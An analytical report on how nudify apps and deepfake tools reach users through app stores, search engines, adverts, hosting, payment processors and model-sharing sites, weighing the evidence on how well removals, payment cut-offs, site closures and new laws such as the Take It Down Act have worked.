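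An app store makes a tool easier to find, install and pay for. The user types a word, taps to install the app and, if the phone already has a payment card on file, buys credits with another tap. Because Apple and Google review apps before offering them, users may assume that an app in the store is safe and legal. This mostly makes people more willing to try a tool. If the store removes the app, a determined user can use a website instead, but a teenager with a passing idea may not bother.

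### Two investigations of the app stores

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that investigates large technology companies, searched Google Play and Apple's App Store for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results, and dozens more apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. The testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist, then asked each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. The project's report, *Broken Promises*, says 64 apps could do this, with 55 on Google Play, 47 in the App Store and 38 of them in both.

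The investigators' definition was broad enough to include any app that would put a woman in a bikini. They also included some apps that they couldn't test for free but whose home screens advertised sexual templates. Many apps, though, produced much more explicit content. DreamFace turned a photo of a woman in a sweater and jeans into a video of her dancing topless, although its terms forbade sexually explicit content and Apple's store rated it suitable for nine-year-olds. AI Dress Up blurred a nude picture with the warning "+18 content detected", then let the user tap to see it.

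Apple's and Google's rules already prohibited sexual content, and Google's specifically banned apps that claim to undress people. After the investigators handed over their list, Apple said it had removed 28 apps (the investigators counted 27), and Google removed 31. That was a little over half of the apps listed for each store.

In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* examined how users would find nudify apps. The investigators entered seven search terms in both Apple's and Google's app stores and tested the first ten results for each. Of the different apps that came up, 18 of 46 on Apple's store and 20 of 49 on Google's could undress women. In three of the seven Apple searches, the first result was an advert for one of these apps. When the investigators typed "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw". Apple's suggestions led them to nine nudify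 apps and Google's to two.

Apple removed 15 apps this time and Google removed seven. Apple also gave six developers 14 days to fix their apps and said it had found no violation in seven other apps, according to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*. Some of the disagreement is over whether bikini pictures count as sexual content. Kindroid, a companion app, produced a bikini picture but refused a topless one, and its maker replied that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition".

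Such an investigation can also lead to changes in the apps themselves. When the investigators retested DreamFace, the face-swap app RemakeFace and the image generator Collart, all three blocked requests for nudes, though they still produced bikini pictures. Such changes can affect people who have already installed the app. Removing an app from the store stops new downloads, but removed apps still worked on the investigators' phones in a later test.

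### Blocked words

ISD's researchers searched both stores for nudify apps in March 2026, using common words for such tools, and found them easily. When they repeated the searches in June, they found none. ISD concluded that both stores had acted against apps openly marketed for undressing people, but warned that ordinary photo editors and face-swap apps could still be used for the same purpose.

Later evidence supports the warning. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). The city attorney's main argument was that the companies had kept processing payments for illegal purchases after nearly a year of warnings. Apple removed three of the apps and began closing their developers' accounts, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки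 для оголення зображень людей* (2026).

In October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) described a larger test with accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy. Both stores now blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". The investigators also tried terms such as "AI photo editor", "AI try on" and "AI kiss", and tested the first 15 results for each term that worked. They found 135 nudify apps available to the boy's accounts. Parental controls made little difference, because the stores base age ratings on what developers write about their apps.

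The empty results in June therefore show that the stores had closed the most obvious route to the apps, not that the apps had gone. This helps somewhat, because a person who searches for "undress" and finds nothing may give up. But users can still learn the name of an app with a harmless description from an advert, a friend or a list of recommended apps, and then search for that name.

### What the download figures measure

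The investigators published download figures from AppMagic, which estimates app sales. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand and made fake nudes with 109 of them, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026).

| Investigation | Apps that could undress people | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January | 55 on Google Play, 47 on Apple's store | 705 million | $117 million |
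| Tech Transparency Project, April | 20 on Google Play and 18 on Apple's store in the main searches | 483 million | $122 million |
| Cornell and Georgetown, June | 109 face-swap apps | Almost 60 million (Google Play only) | Not given |
| Tech Transparency Project, October | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

These numbers don't show growth over time, because the investigators used different search terms each time, some apps appear in more than one row, and the totals for the Tech Transparency Project's investigations count each app's lifetime downloads. A few very popular general-purpose apps can greatly increase a total, which is probably why the October figure is more than eleven times April's. The October figure equals about two downloads for every three people alive, so most of the people who downloaded these apps were surely not making fake nudes.

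Two apps from the January investigation illustrate the problem. AI Dress Up, which is advertised as a way to try on outfits, had over 10 million downloads. Bodiva, which undressed a woman when the user tapped a template called "Show Off Body" and also offered pornographic video templates, had just over 10,000. Almost all of the combined total therefore comes from people who may have only wanted to try on clothes. But a small share of a large audience can still do a lot of harm. If one in a thousand people who downloaded AI Dress Up used it to undress somebody, that would be about 10,000 people, nearly as many as downloaded Bodiva.

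Revenue is a slightly better guide to serious use, but it also includes payments for harmless features. The stores keep up to 30% of purchases inside apps, so their share of the $117 million was at most about $35 million over the apps' lifetimes. They also earn money from adverts in their search results and process purchases of Telegram's in-app currency, which customers can spend on nudify bots.

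### Apple's threat to remove Grok

In January 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. They argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims that getting software from an app store is safer than downloading it directly, according to the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*.

Apple said little in public, but it later told the senators in a letter obtained by NBC News that it had found that both apps violated its rules, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. Apple rejected xAI's first update to Grok as inadequate and warned that it might remove the app, but it approved a second version and Grok stayed in the store, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

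Apple's threat may well have worked. In January, Grok's app was still making sexual images in private after X had restricted Grok's public replies. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the app for its April report, the iPhone and Android versions both refused to undress women. Regulators in several countries were also pressing xAI at the time, so the change can't be credited to Apple alone.

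Apple's threat led to a fix in one product built on Grok, but another still produced images that the first refused. In the same round of tests, an app called Uncensored AI, which used Grok to generate images, turned a photo of a woman in a sweatshirt into a topless picture. Its developer said he had "no idea" that Grok could produce such images and tightened the app's settings.

Threatening to remove an app should work best on a company like xAI, which has a large legitimate business to lose. A developer with many small apps under different names loses much less when Apple removes one.

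### Where visitors to nudify websites come from

Websites don't need an app store's approval, but most people still have to find them. ISD entered common terms into Google, Bing and Yahoo, and all three returned links to nudify tools on the first page. Many of the links led to articles recommending particular apps or Telegram bots, and some of these articles were on unrelated sites, including one about crochet. By contrast, six leading chatbots, including Grok, refused to list any nudify apps.

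ISD also examined traffic to the ten most popular sites in its survey from December 2025 to February 2026. They had 161 million visits in the three months, by Similarweb's estimates. These sources allow a rough calculation of what each company could achieve. If V is the total number of visits, q a channel's share of them, and r the share of its visitors who return another way after it closes, the number of visits lost is

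L = V × q × (1 − r)

The third column of numbers in the table assumes that half return (r = 0.5), which is a guess.

| Source of visits | Visits in three months | Share | Lost if half return another way | Long-run upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (typed address, bookmark) | 84.5 million | 52.5% | – | – |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | 20.2 million | 85 million |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | 13.0 million | 55 million |
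| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | 2.9 million | 12 million |
| Display adverts | 4.4 million | 2.7% | 2.2 million | 9 million |

If search engines removed every link to these sites and nobody found another way back, the sites would at first lose 40.3 million visits, or about 13 million a month. No company can directly cut off the 52.5% who arrive without following a recorded link.

But people who type in an address must have learned it somewhere, so closing a channel should gradually reduce direct visits too. The last column estimates the largest possible effect, assuming that direct visitors first discovered the sites through the same mix of channels as everybody else and that nobody finds a substitute. Search supplied 53% of the visits that were not direct, and 53% of 161 million is 85 million. This estimate is probably too high, because some people search for a site they already know,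 and some direct visits may come from links in private chats, which search engines don't control.

How many people would return depends on how much effort it takes. Only 11% of the PayPal customers of the booter vDOS switched to Bitcoin after PayPal acted. If the same share of search visitors found another route, the ten sites would lose about 36 million visits when search was closed. The share would probably be higher, because trying a different search term or asking on a forum is much easier than buying Bitcoin. Regular customers already know the address, so the people who gave up would mostly be new or weakly motivated users, and the channel's 25% share therefore understates its value.

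Closing the search route completely is also unrealistic, because search engines would have to remove both the tools' own sites and the articles that recommend them, and promoters can publish new articles. Paid search results are easier to control because advertisers need an account. In 2024, Google still displayed promoted results for searches such as "undress apps", even though it had just banned such adverts, according to 404 Media's *Google Search Includes Paid Promotion of Nudify Apps*. In ISD's data, the "paid" category, presumably paid search results, accounted for only 1,406 of the 161 million visits. There is no comparable figure for 2024, but the paid route now brings the largest sites almost no traffic.

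Links on other websites are harder to stop because the people who post them often earn money from them. One nudify site claims to have paid over $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40% of what referred customers spend. If so, those customers spent at least $6.5 million. Similar incentives produce many of the posts on social media. Some TikTok users said they received free credits for each video promoting a tool. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times between November 2025 and April 2026.

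YouTube supplied 1.82 million visits, more than any other social network, although its rules forbid links to sexually explicit sites. X supplied 1.3 million and Reddit 691,000. If YouTube enforced its rule perfectly, the ten sites would directly lose about 1% of their visits.

### Meta's promise and the adverts that continued

Meta's adverts matter much less to the largest sites than the publicity about them suggests. Facebook and Instagram supplied about 855,000 visits, or 0.5% of the total, although the separate figure for display adverts may include some visits from Meta's adverts. The adverts probably matter more to small services. Indicator found that they typically promote websites and apps with tens of thousands of monthly visits or downloads, while the most popular services rely on repeat customers and links from adult websites and content creators.

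In June 2025, Meta promised a crackdown and announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong to stop Joy Timeline HK, the company behind a group of nudify apps called CrushAI, from advertising on its platforms. Other nudifier adverts continued to appear. Indicator counted more than 25,000 on Meta's platforms in 2025. At least 4,431 had appeared since 4 December, and they pointed to 13 websites and six apps. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 3 September 2026) found that many of the new adverts came from repeat offenders whom Meta could easily have detected.

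These totals average about 2,100 adverts a month in 2025 and 1,400 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Meta may have made some progress, but both totals are minimum counts, and advertisers may have become better at disguising what they sell. The number of adverts also doesn't show how many people saw them, since one advert can reach a handful of people or a million. Some of the adverts Indicator found led to services that didn't deliver the promised nudes, apparently because scammers had joined the trade.

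Much of the advertising may pass through a few intermediaries. The Tech Transparency Project traced roughly 7,600 adverts for AI nudify tools to GatherOne, a Beijing agency that Meta had authorised to help Chinese companies advertise abroad, according to The News International's *Meta ran 7,600 China-linked AI nudify ads, report says* (2026). An advertiser that loses its account can try to open another under a new name. An agency would find it harder to replace Meta's authorisation, so Meta could probably achieve more by making agencies responsible for their clients than by deleting adverts one at a time.

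### Apps that change after installation

In November 2026, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and web domains that exploited weaknesses in both the advertising system and the app stores. In *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, Gangwar (2026) writes that researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. Many of the apps looked like language courses or workout coaches. One, called Viefur, offered to turn pet photos into portraits and charged about $4 for 130 digital coins.

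Once installed, each of these apps sent a server the phone's language and how the user had reached the app. The server then showed either the harmless version or a hidden page with dozens of pornographic templates. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) reports that Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, who investigated the network, told WIRED that one apparent trigger for the explicit version was clicking an associated advert on Facebook or Instagram. A reviewer at Apple or Google who opened the app without clicking the advert might therefore see only pet portraits. Blocking searches for words such as "undress" would not stop users who clicked the advert, because it took them straight to the app.

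Apple had tightened its rules against hidden features in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment on the apps available to teenagers. It also explicitly banned apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery. Apple calls adding such functions after review "bait-and-switch" and says it removes developers who do it. To enforce the new rule against a network like this one, reviewers would have to follow the adverts and install the apps as a customer would.

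Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED's investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Meta said it had already banned the operator in 2025. Either Apple didn't know about the ban, or it hadn't connected the operator with the apps in its store.

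## Hosting, payment and model-sharing sites

An operator removed from Apple's App Store can still sell the same service on a website, which nobody reviews in advance. But the website depends on other companies, any of which can refuse the operator as a customer. A domain registrar provides the address, and a hosting company provides server space. Many operators also use a content delivery network, which keeps copies of the pages on computers around the world and absorbs DDoS attacks.

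| Supplier | What it provides | What the operator has to do if it withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | The site's address | Get a new address and tell customers about it |
| Delivery network | Fast pages, protection from attacks | Switch networks, or run a slower and less protected site |
| Hosting company | The server | Copy the site to another server |
| Sign-in provider | A button for using an existing Google or Discord account | Have visitors create an account with a password |
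| Card processor | Payment by card | Find an intermediary or take cryptocurrency |

A site probably loses the most visitors when it loses its address. More than half of the visits to the ten largest nudify sites come from people who type the address or have saved it, and links from search engines and articles also point to the old address. The booters that returned after police seized their domains had far fewer visits than before. Losing a server does less damage, because the operator can point the same address to a new server.

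### A few suppliers behind many sites

In March 2026, ISD ran an automated survey of the technical records of the 181 nudify sites in its dataset. The delivery network Cloudflare served 104 of them (about 58%), and the hosting company Vercel served another 28 (16%). Namecheap registered 65 of the addresses (36%), while GoDaddy and Cloudflare's own registrar each registered about 12%. Lakatos found a similar concentration in 2025, when Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or delivery for 62 of 85 sites.

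These are shares of sites rather than visitors, so Cloudflare may carry much more or much less than 58% of the traffic. Google issued the security certificates for 58% of the sites, but these may be largely the same sites that use Cloudflare, which automatically obtains certificates for its customers, partly from Google. ISD does not suggest that the suppliers knew what these customers were selling.

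Some of the 181 sites also share operators. ISD examined 28 of the busier ones and found at least 12 groups of sites with identical browser icons, five groups that shared a server address and five matches between contact email addresses. In three cases, the terms of service confirmed that sites had the same owner. One operator ran two sites with similar names and three promotional accounts on X, each aimed at a different gender or sexual orientation. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) had already traced several nudify brands to an overlapping set of three companies, with nearly identical payment pages.

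A shared email address or company name is good evidence of common ownership. A shared server address is weaker evidence, because hosting companies often put unrelated customers behind one address, and identical icons could come from a ready-made website kit. There are certainly fewer than 181 operators, but the exact number can't be determined from ISD's clues.

The sites' owners are hard to identify. Four in five of the addresses had private registration records, though so do many ordinary websites. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. One company collected the money and another provided the service. A court or regulator would have to work out whom to pursue, but a supplier can close a customer's account without knowing who the owner is. If the customer uses that account for ten sites, the supplier can close all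 ten at once.

ISD concludes that a few companies, such as Cloudflare, Namecheap and Google, could disrupt a disproportionate share of the market, but it warns that operators can move quickly. The web software that ISD found most often lets an operator who has kept a copy of a site's files quickly put the site back online elsewhere.

By a rough calculation, removals must be frequent to reduce revenue much if sites return quickly. Lakatos estimated that 85 sites earned up to $36 million a year, an average of at most about $1,200 per site per day. If a site came back within a day, as booters typically did, one removal would cost the average operator at most that much, plus revenue from customers who didn't find it again. One removal a year would cost about 0.3% of annual revenue from downtime, and one a week about 14%. These percentages are the same for large and small sites. Repeated removals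 also work better if suppliers act together, since a site that Cloudflare drops can otherwise move to a competitor.

### When suppliers withdrew

In August 2024, journalists at WIRED found sign-in buttons from large technology companies on 16 of the biggest nudify sites. Google's button appeared on all 16, Discord's on 13 and Apple's on six, according to 9to5Mac (2024). The buttons let visitors sign in without creating a new account, and they make a site look as if a well-known company had approved it. AppleInsider's *Deepfake-generating AI websites blocked from using Sign in with Apple* reports that Apple and Discord removed the developers' access after WIRED contacted them, and that Google said it would do the same where sites broke its terms.

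Apple's withdrawal can't have made signing in much harder, because all six sites with its button also had Google's. A year later, Lakatos found Google's sign-in on 53 of 85 sites (62%). That share can't be compared with the 100% in WIRED's sample, because WIRED was looking for sites with such buttons.

No one appears to have published data on whether the sites lost visitors or customers when Apple and Discord withdrew. A first step would have been to compare traffic to the six sites that lost Apple's button with traffic to the other ten, although Discord's simultaneous withdrawal would have made the result harder to interpret.

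Evidence about other suppliers is just as limited. The forum MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after, by its own account, losing a critical service provider. When Telegram removes a bot, users can switch to another with almost no effort. ISD found that operators often use a bot's description to explain what to do if the bot disappears, sometimes with links to a backup bot or a website. A 2024 WIRED investigation cited by ISD found that new bots quickly replaced those that Telegram removed.

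### Card logos and intermediaries

ISD's survey found signs of the payment companies Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 27 and PayPal on 20, along with Visa branding on 19 and Mastercard branding on 14. Anybody can copy a logo onto a page, and ISD did not check whether the sites had working accounts, so these numbers don't show how many sites can take payments through those companies. Of the 27 Stripe detections, 25 were mentions in the site's content and only two were payment code. If ISD's program searched for the word "Square" in the same way, it may also have counted sites that offer square pictures.

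On the sites that ISD examined by hand, card payments went through intermediaries that passed the money on as cryptocurrency. The customer sees a familiar card form, but the bank may see only a payment to the intermediary, which makes it harder for a card company to find the nudify site and cut it off. One site with over a million monthly visitors also recruited people to accept payments through their personal accounts and forward the money. At least four of the 28 sites took Telegram Stars, the app's own currency, and many Telegram bots accept no other form of payment. Customers who pay with Stars don't have to give the bot their card details.

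Some sites also take cryptocurrency directly. ISD's program found references to it on 24 of the 181 sites, which is probably an undercount because some payment services create a new address for each purchase.

Cutting off payments worked well against booters, but the intermediaries make it less effective against nudify sites. When PayPal cut off vDOS, few of its customers switched to Bitcoin. A nudify customer who can still pay by card has little reason to give up. To have a similar effect, card companies would have to either make these intermediaries check whom they collect money for or stop processing their payments. Free trials limit the effect further. A teenager who makes one free picture never reaches the payment page, so payment pressure would prevent that picture only if it made the site unprofitable.

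### Civitai's paid requests

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had much more to lose than a nudify site. It had about 3 million registered users in November 2024, over $5 million from investors, and a large amount of harmless content. It sold its own currency, Buzz, which users could spend on generating images or on "bounties", paid requests for other users to make something.

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to find possible requests for deepfakes of real people, then had a person check each one, which left 323 requests, about 7% of the total. Of these, 289 (about 90%) targeted women and 31 targeted men. Most of the targets were actresses or other public figures, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’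 for Deepfakes of Real People* had found at least one bounty for someone with no significant public presence online.

Bounties let people without the skill to train a LoRA file pay someone else to do it cheaply. Explicit bounties of all kinds paid an average of $6.00 and non-explicit ones $5.30, although some requesters seem to have made further payments elsewhere.

Ghosh and colleagues classified only 24 of the 323 deepfake requests as explicit, which probably understates how many people wanted sexual images. They classified requests by their example pictures and wording, but someone could make an innocent-looking request for a model of an actress and then privately use it to make explicit pictures. The language model also rejected the most explicit example pictures, so the researchers had to rely on titles and descriptions for those requests.

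Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. Civitai also used a notice to tell users that only non-sexual images were allowed in bounties involving real people, but it appeared on only 58% of the explicit deepfake requests, compared with 86% of the non-explicit ones.

### Civitai and the card processors

Pressure from payment companies had a much larger effect. In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped users from earning money with content showing real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor, and announced in May that it would pause card payments from the 23rd, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. LA Weekly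 reported that the processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content in general, so deepfakes were only part of the problem.

On 22 May, the day before card payments stopped, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images depicting real people. The ban covered harmless as well as sexual images of both private individuals and celebrities, including fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to complete the change that week. It also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on intimate images published without consent, which President Trump had signed that week.

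Both the laws and the payment companies may have influenced Civitai, but pressure from the payment companies better explains the ban's deadline and breadth. The Take It Down Act covers the publication of intimate images and doesn't require a website to delete a model that makes ordinary images of Harrison Ford. Civitai had also poorly enforced its own ban on bounties for real people when no payment company was pressing it to act.

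Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. That is more than the 34,439 "Celebrity" models Hawkins and colleagues counted up to December 2024.

In October 2025, Civitai regained standard card payments through Stripe for its Civitai Green service. Its post *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) gives much of the credit to better moderation, including a system for detecting celebrities. Civitai had a strong reason to comply because it could regain card payments. A nudify site lacks that incentive because it would have nothing left to sell if it removed its sexual content.

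Tensor.Art, a competitor, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Such pressure can also affect lawful work. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes payment companies' pressure on the games site Itch.io and their long history of discriminating against sexual content and sex workers. A payment company can act in days without proving harm in court, so its power is useful against abuse but also easy to misapply.

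### Where the files went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and the ban sped up their work. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Searching there for an actress's name would not find them, but a separate archive site linked the old names to the new files. Hugging Face was slow to remove the models, leaving some available for nearly five months despite several requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

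Two larger studies also found deleted models that were still available. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. Of the 23,947 models it found, about three quarters were for sexual content, over a third infringed copyright or similar rights, and only 935 imitated real people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) followed links posted on a 4chan board for sexual requests between January and March 2026. It found 1,451 models described as sexual, and 98.7% of the links to them led to a single archive of models deleted elsewhere.

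| Source | Models counted | Deleted or banned but still available |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | At least 50,000 models of real people deleted from Civitai | Over 5,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | 23,947 harmful models of all kinds | 12% |
| Cui and colleagues | Sexual models that 4chan users shared through the archive | 63% |

None of these figures measures the share of deleted models that survived. The first row suggests at least 10%, but 404 Media counted only the copies it could find on one site, and the archivists were still adding more. Both Wang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues started from models that were still available, so their data could not include models that had vanished completely. The 63% figure is high partly because people use an archive to find what they can't get elsewhere.

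On 24 April 2025, the day after an earlier Civitai rule change, the archive also added a large number of harmful models from Civitai, which made up almost half of all the harmful models in the study dated to that month. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but most uploaders evidently hadn't left Civitai, where the number of new harmful models hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. So many additions on one day look more like automated copying than thousands of separate decisions to move. The figures also cover harmful models of every kind, so they don't measure the effect of the May ban on models of real people.

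The copying depends on relatively few people. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to 424 accounts on Hugging Face, many of which had uploaded in bulk. Hugging Face could therefore remove much of the archive's storage by closing a few hundred accounts and blocking exact copies of known files. The archivists could upload altered copies or use another host, but either would take work, and some files would probably be lost.

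The ban did make these models harder to find. Before May 2025, anybody could find one by searching a popular website for an actress's name, but afterwards they had to know about the archive. That may put off a curious beginner, but it's a small obstacle for people who can already install an image model. The 4chan users adapted almost completely. No study has measured whether people made fewer fake images as a result of the ban.

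Even a complete ban on model files trained on particular people would mostly protect celebrities. Nearly all the sexual models of particular people that Cui and colleagues found on the 4chan board depicted famous women, yet 56% of the fake images and videos posted there showed people who weren't famous. An AI classifier that was right 88% of the time sorted the targets, so it is safer to say "about half". Users can make a fake of a classmate by giving one photo of her to a general image or video model, without a file trained on her face.

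### Models on a home computer

Someone who has already downloaded a model can go on using it after Civitai deletes it, Cloudflare drops the archive and every card company refuses to process payments for it. With a suitable graphics card, they need no website, sign-in button or payment account, and can make as many pictures as they like without an internet connection. Cui and colleagues put the memory needed for a common image model at 8 GB, which many gaming computers have. An older version of a popular video model needs 24 GB, which few have. A guide shared on the 4chan board explained how to cut the time for a short video from 50 minutes to five on consumer hardware. People without a suitable computer may be able to rent computing power, but the supplier could refuse them.

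## Site closures, laws and lawsuits

People who make fakes on their own computers often want an audience, which they can find on forums, where people who can't make fakes also find somebody to ask. Two events in the spring of 2025 might have driven users away from these forums. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. On 5 May, the site MrDeepFakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other sites over the next five months and found no lasting fall in posting, and several increases. Their study is the best causal evidence so far on the effects of closures and laws in this field.

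### Three sites after MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes opened in 2018, a week after Reddit closed its "deepfakes" forum. The GitHub page of DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, later linked to MrDeepFakes as a place to get technical help, according to Ding and colleagues. The timing of MrDeepFakes' closure suggests that the supplier it had lost was worried about the new law, but nobody has confirmed this.

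Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro name only one of the three sites they studied, 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the other two. Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes of well-known adults. Website B is an image site whose users label their posts with tags such as "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". On 4chan, the researchers followed a board for adult requests. They read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts and judged that 86% asked for sexual fakes of real people. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

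For each section, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected cases, from other pornographic sections of the same site. If the whole site goes offline or becomes more popular, the control changes too. They matched weekly counts from November 2024 until the House vote, then followed them for 23 weeks. To judge whether a gap was unusual, they calculated

R = (average squared gap after the vote) / (average squared gap before it)

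For posts on Website A, R was 79, so the typical gap was about nine times (√79) as large after the vote as before. The usual check against chance repeats the calculation for the other sections. Website A's deepfake section ranked first of 27, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

| Section | What they counted | Weekly average compared with the control | Rank of R | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
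| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
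| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The increases differ a lot in relative size. Website A's section averaged about 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, so its increase of 737 was about half the average. The 4chan board averaged about 10,000, so its increase was roughly a third of the average. Website B's 103 extra posts were only about 11% of its section's average.

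Website B's result has the lowest p-values but is the least informative about abuse of real people. Its "AI-generated" tag covers any picture made with AI tools, which could include pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" tag is for pictures altered to look like somebody else, and posts under it barely differed from their control. Users may also have changed how they tagged the same kind of picture. Posting under the "AI-generated" tag dipped slightly until mid-June and then rose, which is rather late if the rise came from people who lost their forum at the beginning of May.

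The 4chan result has a different problem, which is that an incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, and it came back only three days before the House vote. The control allows for a general recovery, because the other boards had been offline too, but not for a backlog of requests, which would affect this board in particular. The extra posts continued through May, though, so a backlog is unlikely to explain all of them.

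### Displacement or growth

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity between sites. Some people probably did move, but the increases look too large for that to be the main explanation. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the increase on Website A alone was more than five times that. An extra 111 contributors a week over 23 weeks comes to about 2,550, while only 1,880 people had ever contributed to MrDeepFakes. Some people may be counted twice, because a contributor counted as newly active after two months without posting, and MrDeepFakes may have been busier in its last year than on average. People who had only watched videos there may also have started to post, but its regular contributors can't account for most of the growth.

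Better tools could account for much of the growth. Deepfake sections grow when image and video models improve, but ordinary pornography sections don't, so using the ordinary sections as a control would mean wrongly attributing this growth to the vote and the closure. A better control would be a section for AI-made pictures of fictional people, which benefits from the same tools but faces little legal risk. Website B's "AI-generated" section may be close to that, and it also grew.

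The timing on Website A also suggests other causes. Posting there began to rise above its control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. The researchers repeated the calculation from 16 March, the deadline for sites to complete a risk assessment under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap stayed about the same, at 763 posts a week, but R rose from 79 to 635 because the early part of the rise now fell after the event, and the control fitted the remaining earlier weeks much more closely. Users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one, or the section may have been growing for unrelated reasons. The British deadline, the American vote and a forum closure fell within about seven weeks, so no calculation on these data can separate their effects.

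Given the study's findings, a large, general fall in posting is unlikely to have occurred. The study doesn't show whether fewer people saw deepfakes, because the researchers counted posts and contributors, not viewers. MrDeepFakes had been the top search result for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, so its closure may have kept some curious people from finding any.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point to a similar case from 2018, when two large sex advertising sites closed two weeks after Congress passed a pair of laws against sex trafficking. Zeng, Danaher and Smith found that within months, advertisements and visits had increased on offshore sites that American courts couldn't reach.

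### From a vote to enforcement

Forum users learned from the House vote that a law was coming, but nobody yet had to delete pictures. The study's data end in September 2025, before the 19 May 2026 deadline for platforms to set up a removal process. The researchers saw no evidence of removals on any of the three sites. Their results therefore concern a site closure and the announcement of a law, and can't show what effect the removal requirement has had since it began.

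British law has had similar delays. In the summer of 2025, Parliament made it an offence to create or request fake intimate images of an adult, but the offence did not come into force until February 2026, after the Grok scandal, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). A separate offence of supplying the tools began on 29 June 2026, and the Home Office published police guidance on it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October. A researcher who looked for the first offence's effect from the day Parliament voted would mostly be measuring months when nobody could be prosecuted under it.

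### The maker, the platform and the supplier

Lawmakers can go after three kinds of target:

| Target | What a successful case achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Person who makes or shares the picture | Punishes that person and may deter others | People nobody can identify |
| Platform that carries the picture | Removes the picture from that platform | Copies on phones and in private chats |
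| Company that supplies the tool | Takes the tool away from all its users | Operators abroad and models already downloaded |

Only the first kind of law directly affects people who run a downloaded model at home. It should work best where the victim knows the offender, as in many school cases, and worst on an anonymous forum. It may also deter people with little motivation who hadn't thought of a fake nude as a crime. The British *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lets courts order an offender to delete the images, and breaking the order is a further crime, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).

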